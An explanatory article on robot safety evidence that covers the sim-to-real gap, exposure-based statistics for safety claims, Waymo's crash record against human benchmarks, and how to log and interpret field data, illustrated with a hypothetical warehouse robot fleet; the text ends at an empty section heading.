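# Field data and simulation for robot safety, and the sim-to-real gap

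## Why robot safety needs both field data and simulation

Robot safety means preventing robots from injuring people or damaging their surroundings. For decades, engineers achieved it mainly by putting industrial arms behind fences, on production lines designed so that nothing unexpected could happen. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and walking robots have no such protection. They meet combinations of events that nobody specified in advance, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and human supervisors cannot resolve every one.

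Developers use field data and simulators to learn how a robot will behave. Field data are records of real robots at work, including accidents, near misses and moments when a person had to take over. A simulator is a program that computes what a robot would sense and what its actions would cause. Field data contain few dangerous situations, because a robot fit for service seldom gets into them and nobody may deliberately put people at risk to create them. A simulator can produce thousands of these situations, but its results always differ somewhat from what would really happen. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap.

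### Policies, closed loops and simulators

The program under test is the robot's policy, which turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers used to write it as a chain of separate modules for perception, planning and control. Increasingly, they train a neural network to do part or all of this, either by having it imitate recorded demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An inspector can't tell from a learned policy's code how the robot will react to a worker kneeling in its path, and has to run the policy to find out.

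A robot's actions change what it senses next. For example, a vehicle that drifts left has a different view of the road a second later. A closed-loop test preserves this dependence. An alternative that needs fewer resources is to feed the policy a fixed recording and compare its choices with the original driver's. The recording continues as if that driver were still in control, so it never shows the consequences of the policy's mistakes.

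Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitating policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's own path, its performance over T steps can fall short of the demonstrator's by an amount that grows as T²ε. Simply adding up the errors would give Tε, which is smaller by a factor of about 100 over 100 steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that an early mistake takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is worse.

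A simulator makes closed-loop tests inexpensive to run. At every time step, it computes the next state of the scene from the current state (positions, speeds, contacts) and the robot's action. It also uses the state to compute what the cameras and other sensors would report. The developer supplies the starting situations and the rule that decides whether a run counts as a success. The calculations, starting situations and success rule can each differ from reality, so the sim-to-real gap can have several causes at once.

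### A fleet of warehouse robots

Suppose a warehouse operates 200 wheeled robots, each with one arm. The robots take boxes and loose goods from the shelves and carry them to a packing station. People work in the same aisles, where they restock shelves, cross in front of the robots and sometimes reach into a shelf that a robot is picking from. All the robots run the same learned policy, which controls their wheels and joints using input from cameras, a laser scanner and force sensors in the arm. A simpler, separate controller stops a robot when the scanner detects something too close, and a remote supervisor can take over. The robots work 16 hours a day over two shifts, so the fleet accumulates 3,200 robot-hours daily.

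The operator has approved the robots for one building with level, dry floors and normal lighting, for loads up to 10 kilograms, and for aisles that only trained adult staff may enter. These limits make up the operational domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which a robot is approved. A claim that the fleet is safe applies only within this domain, so it does not cover a wet floor after a roof leak or a school visit.

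Now the developer has trained a new policy that picks faster, and somebody must decide whether it may replace the old one. The worry is that a robot will strike a person at the end of an aisle or trap a hand against a shelf with its arm. The old policy has produced few such events, and the new one has no record.

### What each source supplies

| | Simulation | Real operation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | Available on demand, with nobody at risk | Rare, and wrong to provoke |
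| Labels | Exact positions, contacts and forces | Estimates from imperfect sensors |
| Repetition | The same moment again, with one thing changed | No two runs quite alike |
| Volume | Thousands of runs in parallel | One hour of data per robot-hour |
| Contact and motors | As good as the model | The true behaviour, though often without its cause |
| How often a situation occurs | The developer's assumption | A count |
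| Situations nobody imagined | Absent, unless a learned model happens to generate them | Present, sooner or later |

Simulation can produce data in volumes that are hard to match by other means. *Physical AI* illustrates this with two datasets. For Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1, developers generated 780,000 simulated runs in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. For DROID, a dataset of real robot-arm runs, 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 76,000 runs. Simulated runs take less work partly because a simulator can restore any saved state exactly, whereas in a real warehouse someone has to put the boxes back on the shelf.

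An engineer can also restore the exact moment before a simulated collision and replay it with a slower approach, a heavier load or a more slippery floor to find out which change would have prevented the impact. This experiment is impossible on a real robot. *Physical AI* cautions that the finding concerns the model. A policy's sensitivity to friction in the simulator is evidence about real floors only once somebody has checked the simulated friction against measurements.

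Real operation includes physics that developers leave out of their simulators. One example, from the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), is the battery. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with the cell's temperature and age, but developers rarely model these effects. A warehouse robot late in its shift may therefore accelerate more slowly or lift with less force than it does in simulation. Gears also wear and cables stiffen, so a simulator that once matched a fleet may no longer match it a few months later.

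People are harder to model than batteries. Developers usually represent them as simple agents with preset paths and a few basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit wrong assumptions about them. If every simulated worker steps back when a robot approaches, training gives the policy no incentive to yield. This may well be the most serious weakness of simulation for safety claims about robots around people, and better contact physics would not fix it.

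Field data are also needed to measure how often a situation arises, while simulation can help estimate how often the robot fails in it. Suppose simulation indicates that the new policy fails to stop in one of every 10,000 cases in which a worker steps out from behind a shelf. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often workers step out. If they do so once per 500 robot-hours, the fleet would average one such collision every 5 million robot-hours, or a little over four years. If they do so once per 50 robot-hours, it would average one about every five months.

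Simulations also leave out situations that nobody thought to include. *Physical AI* describes an illustrative fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots' pulls keep stalling, but when engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, the drawer opens easily. The real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated one lacks. More simulated pulls would not have revealed either part. *Position* (2026), which argues that robots should keep learning after deployment, lists such unforeseen situations and ageing hardware as reasons a policy trained once in simulation does not stay adequate.

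### Why walking transfers and handling objects often does not

How much the gap matters depends on the task. Simulation has been especially successful for walking. In March 2025, the robotics company Figure reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train a virtual copy of its humanoid to walk over millions of attempts, and that the resulting policy worked on the physical robot. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, nearly every company that makes humanoids now does the same. Skild, another robotics company, trained a controller for 1,000 simulated years, and it kept a four-legged robot moving after engineers had sawed its legs in half.

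The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) rates physical contact as central to both locomotion and manipulation. Walking seems to be easier because of the kind of contact involved, not the amount. A leg is a chain of rigid parts that meets the ground in a few ways, and standard rigid-body physics describes that well enough for most purposes. Developers can cover much of the remaining uncertainty by varying the simulated terrain and motor behaviour during training. If a foot slips slightly, the robot also has a chance to recover at the next step.

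A robot hand handles objects of many shapes and materials, and small errors in simulated friction or stiffness can change whether a task succeeds. Many physics engines soften contact slightly to keep the calculation stable. *Physical AI* notes that a simulated part may therefore slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam. The robot must also find an object by sight before grasping it, and rendered images differ from camera images.

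Manipulation would also be hard to learn in a perfect simulator, because random trial and error almost never succeeds. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail. When they rewarded only the finished job, the hand didn't learn the task. When they added rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. Demonstrations can be recorded in a simulator, so this result is evidence for the value of human data more than for the value of real robots, which are needed because simulated physics is imperfect.

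Simulation has also made progress in manipulation. A project at the Allen Institute for AI trained a policy on 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 environments, and a real arm using that policy could put an apple on a plate. *Physical AI* reports that a model pretrained only on the 630,000 simulated runs in InternData-A1 performed as well as a model with the same architecture pretrained largely on real data. Both results mostly involve tasks where success depends on geometry. The Allen Institute's researchers explicitly excluded tight insertion, cloth, rope and food. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised their project, and Skild's chief executive Deepak Pathak expect that enough variety in simulation will close the remaining gap, but most of the experts interviewed by Understanding AI do not share that optimism.

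This suggests that the developer could probably train the warehouse robot to drive, and to pick rigid boxes from open shelves, largely in simulation. Training it to pick up bags of clothing, or items from tightly packed shelves, will require data from real grasps.

### Training data and safety evidence

Whether a policy works after it leaves the simulator and whether it is safe are separate questions, and the same data can be good for answering one and bad for answering the other. Developers use both field data and simulation to train a policy and to estimate how often it will cause harm. Data are good for training if they improve the policy, but they are good for estimating harm only if the estimate is close to the truth.

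Training can tolerate a good deal of simulator error. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the mismatch between the simulated and real environments from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average score in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the environments differ greatly, provided that the policy copes with both. They also cite work in which a learned model that was accurate mainly in high-reward situations gave better control than one with uniform accuracy. Such a model suits training, but a safety claim depends on the low-reward moments just before a collision, where the model may be inaccurate.

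An average score also hides rare events. Suppose the warehouse policy causes a harmful contact once per million picks in simulation and once per 100,000 in reality. The two success rates differ by only 0.0009 percentage points, which no training team would notice, but the simulation underestimates the rate of harmful contact by a factor of ten. Simulator errors are also likely to be harmful on average, because training favors whatever scores well, including risky motions that a flaw in the simulator makes look successful.

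*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm, scores safety separately from success. Depending on the fine-tuned policy, between 6 and 21 percent of successful simulated runs broke a safety rule, for instance by knocking something over. The researchers then compared simulation with a physical arm in twelve matched conditions, using three policies. Success rates in the two settings were strongly correlated (0.91), but safety violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

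The study is small, so the second figure should be interpreted cautiously. With 30 runs per condition in each setting, a true violation rate of 20 percent could easily be measured as 10 or 30 percent. The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real runs while software judged the simulated ones. Violation rates may also have varied too little between conditions for a correlation to be detectable. Even so, validating this simulator on success rates would have shown excellent agreement without giving any grounds for trusting its violation rates.

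Kim and colleagues accept robustness as safety evidence only where a study links it to a reduction in some hazard. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) argues that simulation alone cannot establish that a robot is fit for a process. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) proposes a method for deciding which simulator-trained policies may be deployed. The method's safety guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy; a poor simulator only increases the amount of real experience the method needs.

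Real experience is scarce, though, and developers must divide it among training, correcting the simulator and the final check. *Physical AI* states that runs engineers used to fit a simulator cannot show that the fit is accurate, and that trials they used to choose a policy cannot certify it. Suppose the warehouse fleet logs 300 near misses in a quarter. If the developer trains the new policy on all of them, good behaviour in those 300 situations shows that the policy learned from them, but it is little evidence of how the policy will handle the next near miss. To test that, the developer has to set some of the 300 aside before training.

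## How much real operation a safety claim requires

Somebody has to say what the final check should show before the warehouse developer can decide how many robot-hours to keep for it. "Safe enough" is testable only as a rate of events of a given severity per unit of exposure, compared with some standard. The choice of severity, unit or standard can change the verdict. The fleet will have far more events if bruises count as injuries than if only broken bones do. If the new policy picks 20 percent faster and is as likely as the old one to hurt somebody on any given pick, its injury rate per pick stays the same, but its rate per hour rises by 20 percent. Hours are probably the better unit here, because the people in the aisles are at risk for as long as they work beside the robots.

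The standard could be the old policy's record, the record of people doing the same work by hand, or a fixed limit. Suppose the operator chooses a limit of one injurious contact per million robot-hours.

Both sides of a comparison must also count the same thing. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, gives an example. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts a crash whenever one of its own vehicles is involved, so the right benchmark is 3.3. If the benchmark were 1.9, a fleet as safe as the average driver would appear to crash nearly 80 percent more often.

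### The zero-event bound

The simplest case is a fleet that hurts nobody. Suppose injuries occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per robot-hour. The number of injuries in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is e^(−λT). A fleet running exactly at the limit could get through T hours without an injury by luck. The operator wants the probability of such luck to be no higher than some small α, so it sets e^(−λT) equal to α and solves for the exposure:

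T = −ln(α) / λ

At 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the exposure needed is about 3 divided by the rate. A limit of one injury per million hours therefore requires 3 million hours without an injury. If each of the 200 robots works two shifts a day for 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, the fleet logs 800,000 hours a year and needs 3.7 years. Running two shifts every day of the year would shorten this to about two and a half years.

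*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence describes the test. At 95 percent confidence, a fleet that was worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. People often misread the 95 percent as the probability that the fleet meets the limit.

Even a fleet that is safer than required can easily fail the test. A fleet with half the permitted injury rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. For an 80 percent chance, a fleet would need an injury rate about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate.

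Independence is a strong assumption for robots that share one policy and one building. If the staff get new reflective vests and the cameras misread them, every robot has the same fault on the same day, and years of earlier operating data won't show it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a more conservative calculation for assessors who doubt that a self-driving car's successive miles are independent.

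### What one injury changes

Suppose a robot traps a worker's hand in the third year. The operator now needs enough operating hours, T, that a fleet with an injury rate λ exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of causing one injury or none. Solving e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 4.74, so the requirement rises from 3 million hours to 4.74 million, or 5.9 years of operation. A second injury would raise it to 6.3 million hours, or nearly eight years.

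Running the fleet for longer after an injury raises the chance that an unsafe fleet passes. If an operator stops at 3 million hours when nobody has been hurt, and otherwise continues to 4.74 million, an unsafe fleet has two chances to pass. For a fleet exactly at the limit, the overall chance of passing is about 7.6 percent instead of 5 percent. The operator can correct for this by planning the extension in advance and requiring more hours at both points.

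The cause of the injury matters more than the arithmetic. If engineers find a fault and retrain the policy, the robots now run a different program from the one they ran during the logged hours. If engineers find no fault, they may attribute the injury to chance and ask to continue, and whoever decides has only the count to go by.

### RAND's calculation for driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the policy research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 American average of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. It gave the zero-event formula as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without the event. For rare events, this gives the same answer as the Poisson version.

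| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no events, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

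All the figures use 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The miles needed to demonstrate an improvement grow roughly with the inverse square of its size, so it would take 215 billion miles to show that the cars were 5 percent safer than people.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that a vehicle is safe with respect to deaths and injuries. They considered their figures optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. A stricter target requires more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets its target at half of a human rate of 1.42 deaths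 per 100 million miles, applies a safety factor of two, and arrives at 844 million miles without a death.

Other evidence can reduce the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a limited belief before road testing, such as 90 percent confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation then assigns the remaining 10 percent to the car being only just worse than a human driver, the possibility that a clean record is least able to rule out. With this starting belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts with 10 percent confidence instead of 90, the requirement is 476 million miles.

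If the warehouse operator starts out 90 percent confident that the rate is 100 times below the limit, the required operation would fall from 3 million hours to about 755,000, a little under a year. The operator needs evidence for that confidence, such as verification of the separate controller that stops the robot, or simulated tests. An operator that starts out overconfident will end the test too early.

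The number of years in RAND's calculation depends on the size of the fleet, but the number of miles does not. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark, in crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of fault:

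| Severity | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and leaves out freeways. It also adjusts the any-injury benchmark upward to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

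The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 88 and 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had found much the same pattern at 56.7 million miles. Intersection injury crashes were 96 percent lower in that study (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent).

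The total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it is too small to show that the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even zero deaths would fall just short of 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 21 percent chance of recording one death or none. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. For that combined category, its figures imply about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts.

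The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reported in an independent analysis that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, and in 81 percent fewer injury crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, July 2026). The analysis covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities and included minor crashes if a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. The reduction in all crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate.

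The researchers judged that only 22 percent of 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles were serious enough to report. Of these qualifying crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar written standard and obtained 26.8 percent, counting doubtful cases. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the overall reduction would be about 61 percent, so the judgement would change the size of the result but not reverse it.

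### Disputes over the human benchmark

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to the comparison with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A machine can beat it and still cause deaths that an attentive driver would have avoided. Waymo replies that its figures measure the change from current conditions, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

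Insurance data allow a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for human drivers in recent cars with driver-assistance features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. It is still unknown whether a comparison with attentive drivers would narrow it further.

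Driverless taxis sometimes travel empty to their next customer, which can lower their injury rate because nobody is on board to be hurt. Jang found that, among crashes above a certain severity, 28 percent of driverless cars' crashes injured somebody, against 66 percent of human-driven cars' crashes. Excluding crashes in which the driverless car was empty raised the 28 percent to 44 percent and closed about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Since airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent as injury crashes, empty cars probably account for only a modest part of Waymo's lower injury rate per mile.

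Even an apparently objective measure of crash severity, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead. In Jang's federal data, only the automated vehicle was towed after 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed after 159. Automated cars are usually stationary when someone else hits them, so damage does not explain the imbalance. Operators tow any automated car that can't resume driving itself, sometimes only because a sensor broke. Counting every crash that leads to a tow as serious would make the automated fleets look worse than they are.

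Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other operators. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo volunteers its mileage while others do not. Mileage alone is also not enough to compare rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a comparison is only as valid as its match in geography, road type and operating conditions.

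None of these objections seems large enough to explain a more than fivefold difference in injury crashes, so Waymo's cars have probably injured fewer people per mile than average human drivers would have on the same streets.

### New software and new cities

That conclusion is about past driving, and Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software. The company says that splitting the record would leave too few miles for each version, and that recent miles already make up most of the total. Before releasing a version, it uses a separate process to decide whether that version is safe enough, and it later uses the crash record to check that process.

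Papers disagree about how much of the operating record from old software carries over to new software. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strictest position, that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says each version needs some road testing of its own.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version needs to drive. In their example, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessors no longer have a direct reason to believe that the new version is 100 times safer than a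 human, only a fairly weak belief that it is no worse than the old one.

The warehouse developer would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it retrains the policy every quarter, each version logs about 200,000 hours. If a version injures nobody in that time, its record shows only that it causes fewer than 15 injuries per million hours. Suppose that 14 successive versions are harmless and the fifteenth causes injuries at five times the permitted rate. There is a 37 percent chance that the fifteenth will injure nobody in its quarter, and the fleet will then have a clean record of 3 million hours while running its most dangerous version.

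A record pooled across versions is better evidence about how the developer builds and checks them than about the version now in use. If that process has produced many safe releases, the next is more likely to be safe, provided the process has not changed and the new release is not unusually different.

A safety record from one city is also a poor guide to how difficult another will be. Waymo's own benchmark for human injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. None of its cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Local records can look more conclusive than they are. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles.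 Cars no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 15 percent chance of the same result.

### The first deployment

The new warehouse policy has no operating record. The operator can't demand 3 million injury-free hours before release, because only released robots can log them. Collecting those hours also puts people at risk. If the policy's true injury rate is exactly at the limit, the robots will injure three workers on average over 3 million hours.

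Kalra and Paddock recommended small pilot deployments, regulations that change as evidence accumulates, and other kinds of test, including simulation, which can estimate rare failure rates faster. The operator can also count milder events. In the RAND figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so counting injuries instead cuts the mileage needed by the same factor. If the warehouse robots have to stop sharply for a person once every 1,000 hours, the fleet will have about 800 such near misses in its first year. To use them as safety evidence, the operator must know how many sharp stops correspond to one injury, and cannot learn that from a fleet that has never hurt anyone.

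## Collecting safety data from live operation

Near misses can help an operator estimate risk even when its fleet has caused no injuries. If approaches to people become rarer in a regular way as the distance shrinks, the operator can extend the pattern to zero distance to estimate how often a robot will touch somebody. This only works if the robots measured the distances accurately and the operator knows how many hours of operation the data covers and under what conditions.

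### What to record

*The Robot Data Factory* judges a recording by how informative the event was and how well the sensors captured it. By this standard, a failed run can be excellent data if the recording shows what caused the failure and how it ended. A log that reads only "contact, 14:32" after a robot bumps a worker's elbow is almost useless to engineers.

To explain a contact, engineers need the camera, laser and force readings on one clock. If a robot and a worker approach each other at a combined 3 metres per second, a 50-millisecond error in the camera's timestamps can make the reconstructed distance wrong by 15 centimetres. Engineers also need a record of both the motion the policy commanded and the motion measured at the wheels and joints. When a robot rolls into somebody, retraining the policy would help if it never commanded a stop, but not if it commanded one and the wheels skidded.

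Delays matter most when a remote supervisor is the last resort. If a stop command takes 0.2 seconds to cross the network, a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres before receiving it. *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines*, a company-published feature from The Infinite Loop by Nebius, describes an early job in San Francisco where a construction robot's Wi-Fi became unusably slow because of the many networks in a neighbouring 30-storey building. Its maker, Dusty Robotics, had scattered debris from building sites over its office floor to make tests realistic, but the office had no such interference.

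Every record needs the software version and the age of the hardware. Pooling hours across software versions can hide a dangerous release. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. Comparing software versions would not have revealed that cause.

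Calculating an incident rate requires the total hours of operation, so the operator should log uneventful hours too, broken down by floor, lighting, load, speed and number of people nearby. It is hard to predict which conditions will matter. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a very rough carpet. Fetch Robotics had assumed in simulation that people would always go to the nearest robot, but they didn't, and this had a large effect on how well its warehouse software performed.

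The unit of exposure needs a definition as well. Burro, which makes robots for farms and other outdoor work, claims 600,000 hours and 165,000 miles of autonomous operation, according to FloralDaily's *US OH flower farm expands autonomous robot fleet*. These figures imply an average speed of less than 0.3 miles per hour, about a tenth of walking pace, so the robots presumably stood still much of the time. One injury during that operation would give a rate of 1.7 per million hours or 6.1 per million miles, and the hourly rate would understate the risk of being near a moving robot.

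In *Simulation Didn't Teach us This*, Burro's head of engineering, Sood (2026), gives sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments as examples of conditions that no simulation predicted. This too is a vendor's account, though it is consistent with what the other companies report. Burro also claims on its website that it has already fixed "the infinite problems you will encounter at your site", which no operating record could establish.

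### Choosing which moments to store

If each warehouse robot's sensors produce 20 gigabytes an hour, the fleet produces 64 terabytes a day. The developer can keep positions, commands and conditions for every hour, because they take up little space, but can keep only some of the video and laser scans. Robots commonly hold the most recent minute of this data in memory and, when a trigger fires, save it permanently along with the minute that follows.

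| Trigger | Illustrative setting | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Unexpected force above 50 newtons on the arm | Contact with a part that has no force sensor |
| Hard braking | Deceleration above 2 m/s² | A robot that should have braked and didn't |
| Least distance | A person within 0.3 m of a moving robot | People whom the sensors failed to detect |
| Planner disagreement | The policy and a second planner choose clearly different paths | Mistakes that both make |
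| Takeover | Any intervention by a supervisor | Trouble that the supervisor didn't notice |

Minimum distance is a crude measure, because a robot creeping past a worker 0.25 m away is less dangerous than one heading at full speed for a worker 1.5 m away. Traffic engineers have measures that include speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and a common threshold is 1.5 seconds. The proportion of stopping distance is the distance to the point of conflict divided by the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop. If it is below 1, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. Engineers can calculate it only after the event, so they can use it to choose which recordings to store but not to trigger a robot's brakes.

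No single measure is valid everywhere, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources. The simple form of time to collision assumes that both parties move along one line. Li and colleagues, cited in the review, found that its values could differ by about 20 percent from a calculation that includes each party's shape and heading, even when a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away. The simple form is biased or undefined when paths cross, which is a serious limitation in a warehouse where people step out from between shelves.

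Besides the triggered events, the developer needs a random sample of ordinary operation. If 30 percent of hard stops happen near the loading door, that is a warning sign only if the robots spend much less than 30 percent of their time there. The sample can also show which events the triggers miss. Suppose the developer stores 1 percent of the fleet's hours, or 8,000 hours a year, and reviewers find no close approach that the triggers missed. By the same arithmetic as for a fleet without injuries, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the triggers miss fewer than one approach per 2,700 hours. That still allows up to 300 missed approaches a year, so a sample of this size reliably reveals only the kinds of events that the triggers miss often.

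### Running a new policy silently

Developers can also test a new policy in the field before it controls the robot, which engineers often call shadow mode. The new policy receives the same sensor readings as the current policy and computes an action at every step, but the motors receive only the current policy's commands. The robot records the moments when the two policies disagree.

Suppose the warehouse developer runs its faster-picking policy this way for three months, and the robots come within 0.3 m of a person 200 times. In 12 of those cases, the new policy would have started braking at least 0.3 seconds later than the old one. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.45 m in that time, which is more than the 0.3 m margin, so the developer has found a potentially dangerous fault without exposing anyone to it.

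Silent running tests the new policy with real people, lighting and sensor faults, and it shows whether the robot's computer can run the policy fast enough. Like a fixed recording, though, it isn't a closed-loop test, so only the first moment of a disagreement is good evidence. The late-braking policy might have steered around the worker, or it might already have been going faster. The developer can therefore use silent running to find reasons to reject a policy, but not to estimate a contact rate.

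### How field records mislead

When a supervisor takes over, nobody finds out what the policy would have done next. Suppose a fleet logs 40 takeovers and no contacts in 200,000 hours. The policy's own contact rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 40 situations would have ended in contact, to 200 per million hours, if all of them would have. Engineers can narrow this range by simulating what would have followed each takeover, subject to the simulator's errors. Supervisors also differ in how early they intervene. A nervous one leaves a log with many takeovers and few near misses, so the same policy can look quite different at two sites.

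An operator who takes over from the policy can cause new problems. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that remote operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. Accidents also happen when an operator forgets about the connection and makes a sudden movement that the robot can't handle. The log must mark exactly when control changed, or engineers may blame the policy for the operator's mistake.

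Operators also tend to put robots where they expect them to do well. Suppose close approaches happen once per 10,000 hours in quiet aisles and 19 times per 10,000 hours in busy ones. Under the old policy, robots spend half their hours in each type of aisle and average 10 close approaches per 10,000 hours. A cautious operator then runs the new policy in quiet aisles for 90 percent of its hours, and the average falls to 2.8. The new policy appears 72 percent safer, even if the two perform identically in every aisle. Comparing the policies separately for each condition removes this bias, so the robots must log exposure by condition. Field data also don't cover work that robots can't do yet. Skild's chief executive told Understanding AI that there is a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a robot has to be somewhat useful before its deployment produces good data.

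The most serious bias is probably that a robot can't log a near miss with a person it failed to detect. It may pass within 10 centimetres of a kneeling worker, classify her as a box and record nothing unusual. Salah and colleagues report that tracking software sometimes swaps two identities or briefly loses track of someone, and that these errors cluster where two parties are working out who goes first. A system can score well on standard benchmarks and still lose track of people just as they come close. Filters remove false jumps in speed, but heavy filtering can also smooth out a real swerve. Sensors fixed to the building, workers' reports and fresh dents in the shelves provide independent evidence.

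Those reports depend on who is asked to report what. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation of records from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency. The investigation found that vehicles belonging to Waymo and to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in a year. The records are incomplete, largely because OSHA's reporting requirements are narrow. Similarly, a warehouse that encourages workers to report every bruise will look worse than one where workers don't report their injuries.

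### From close approaches to contacts

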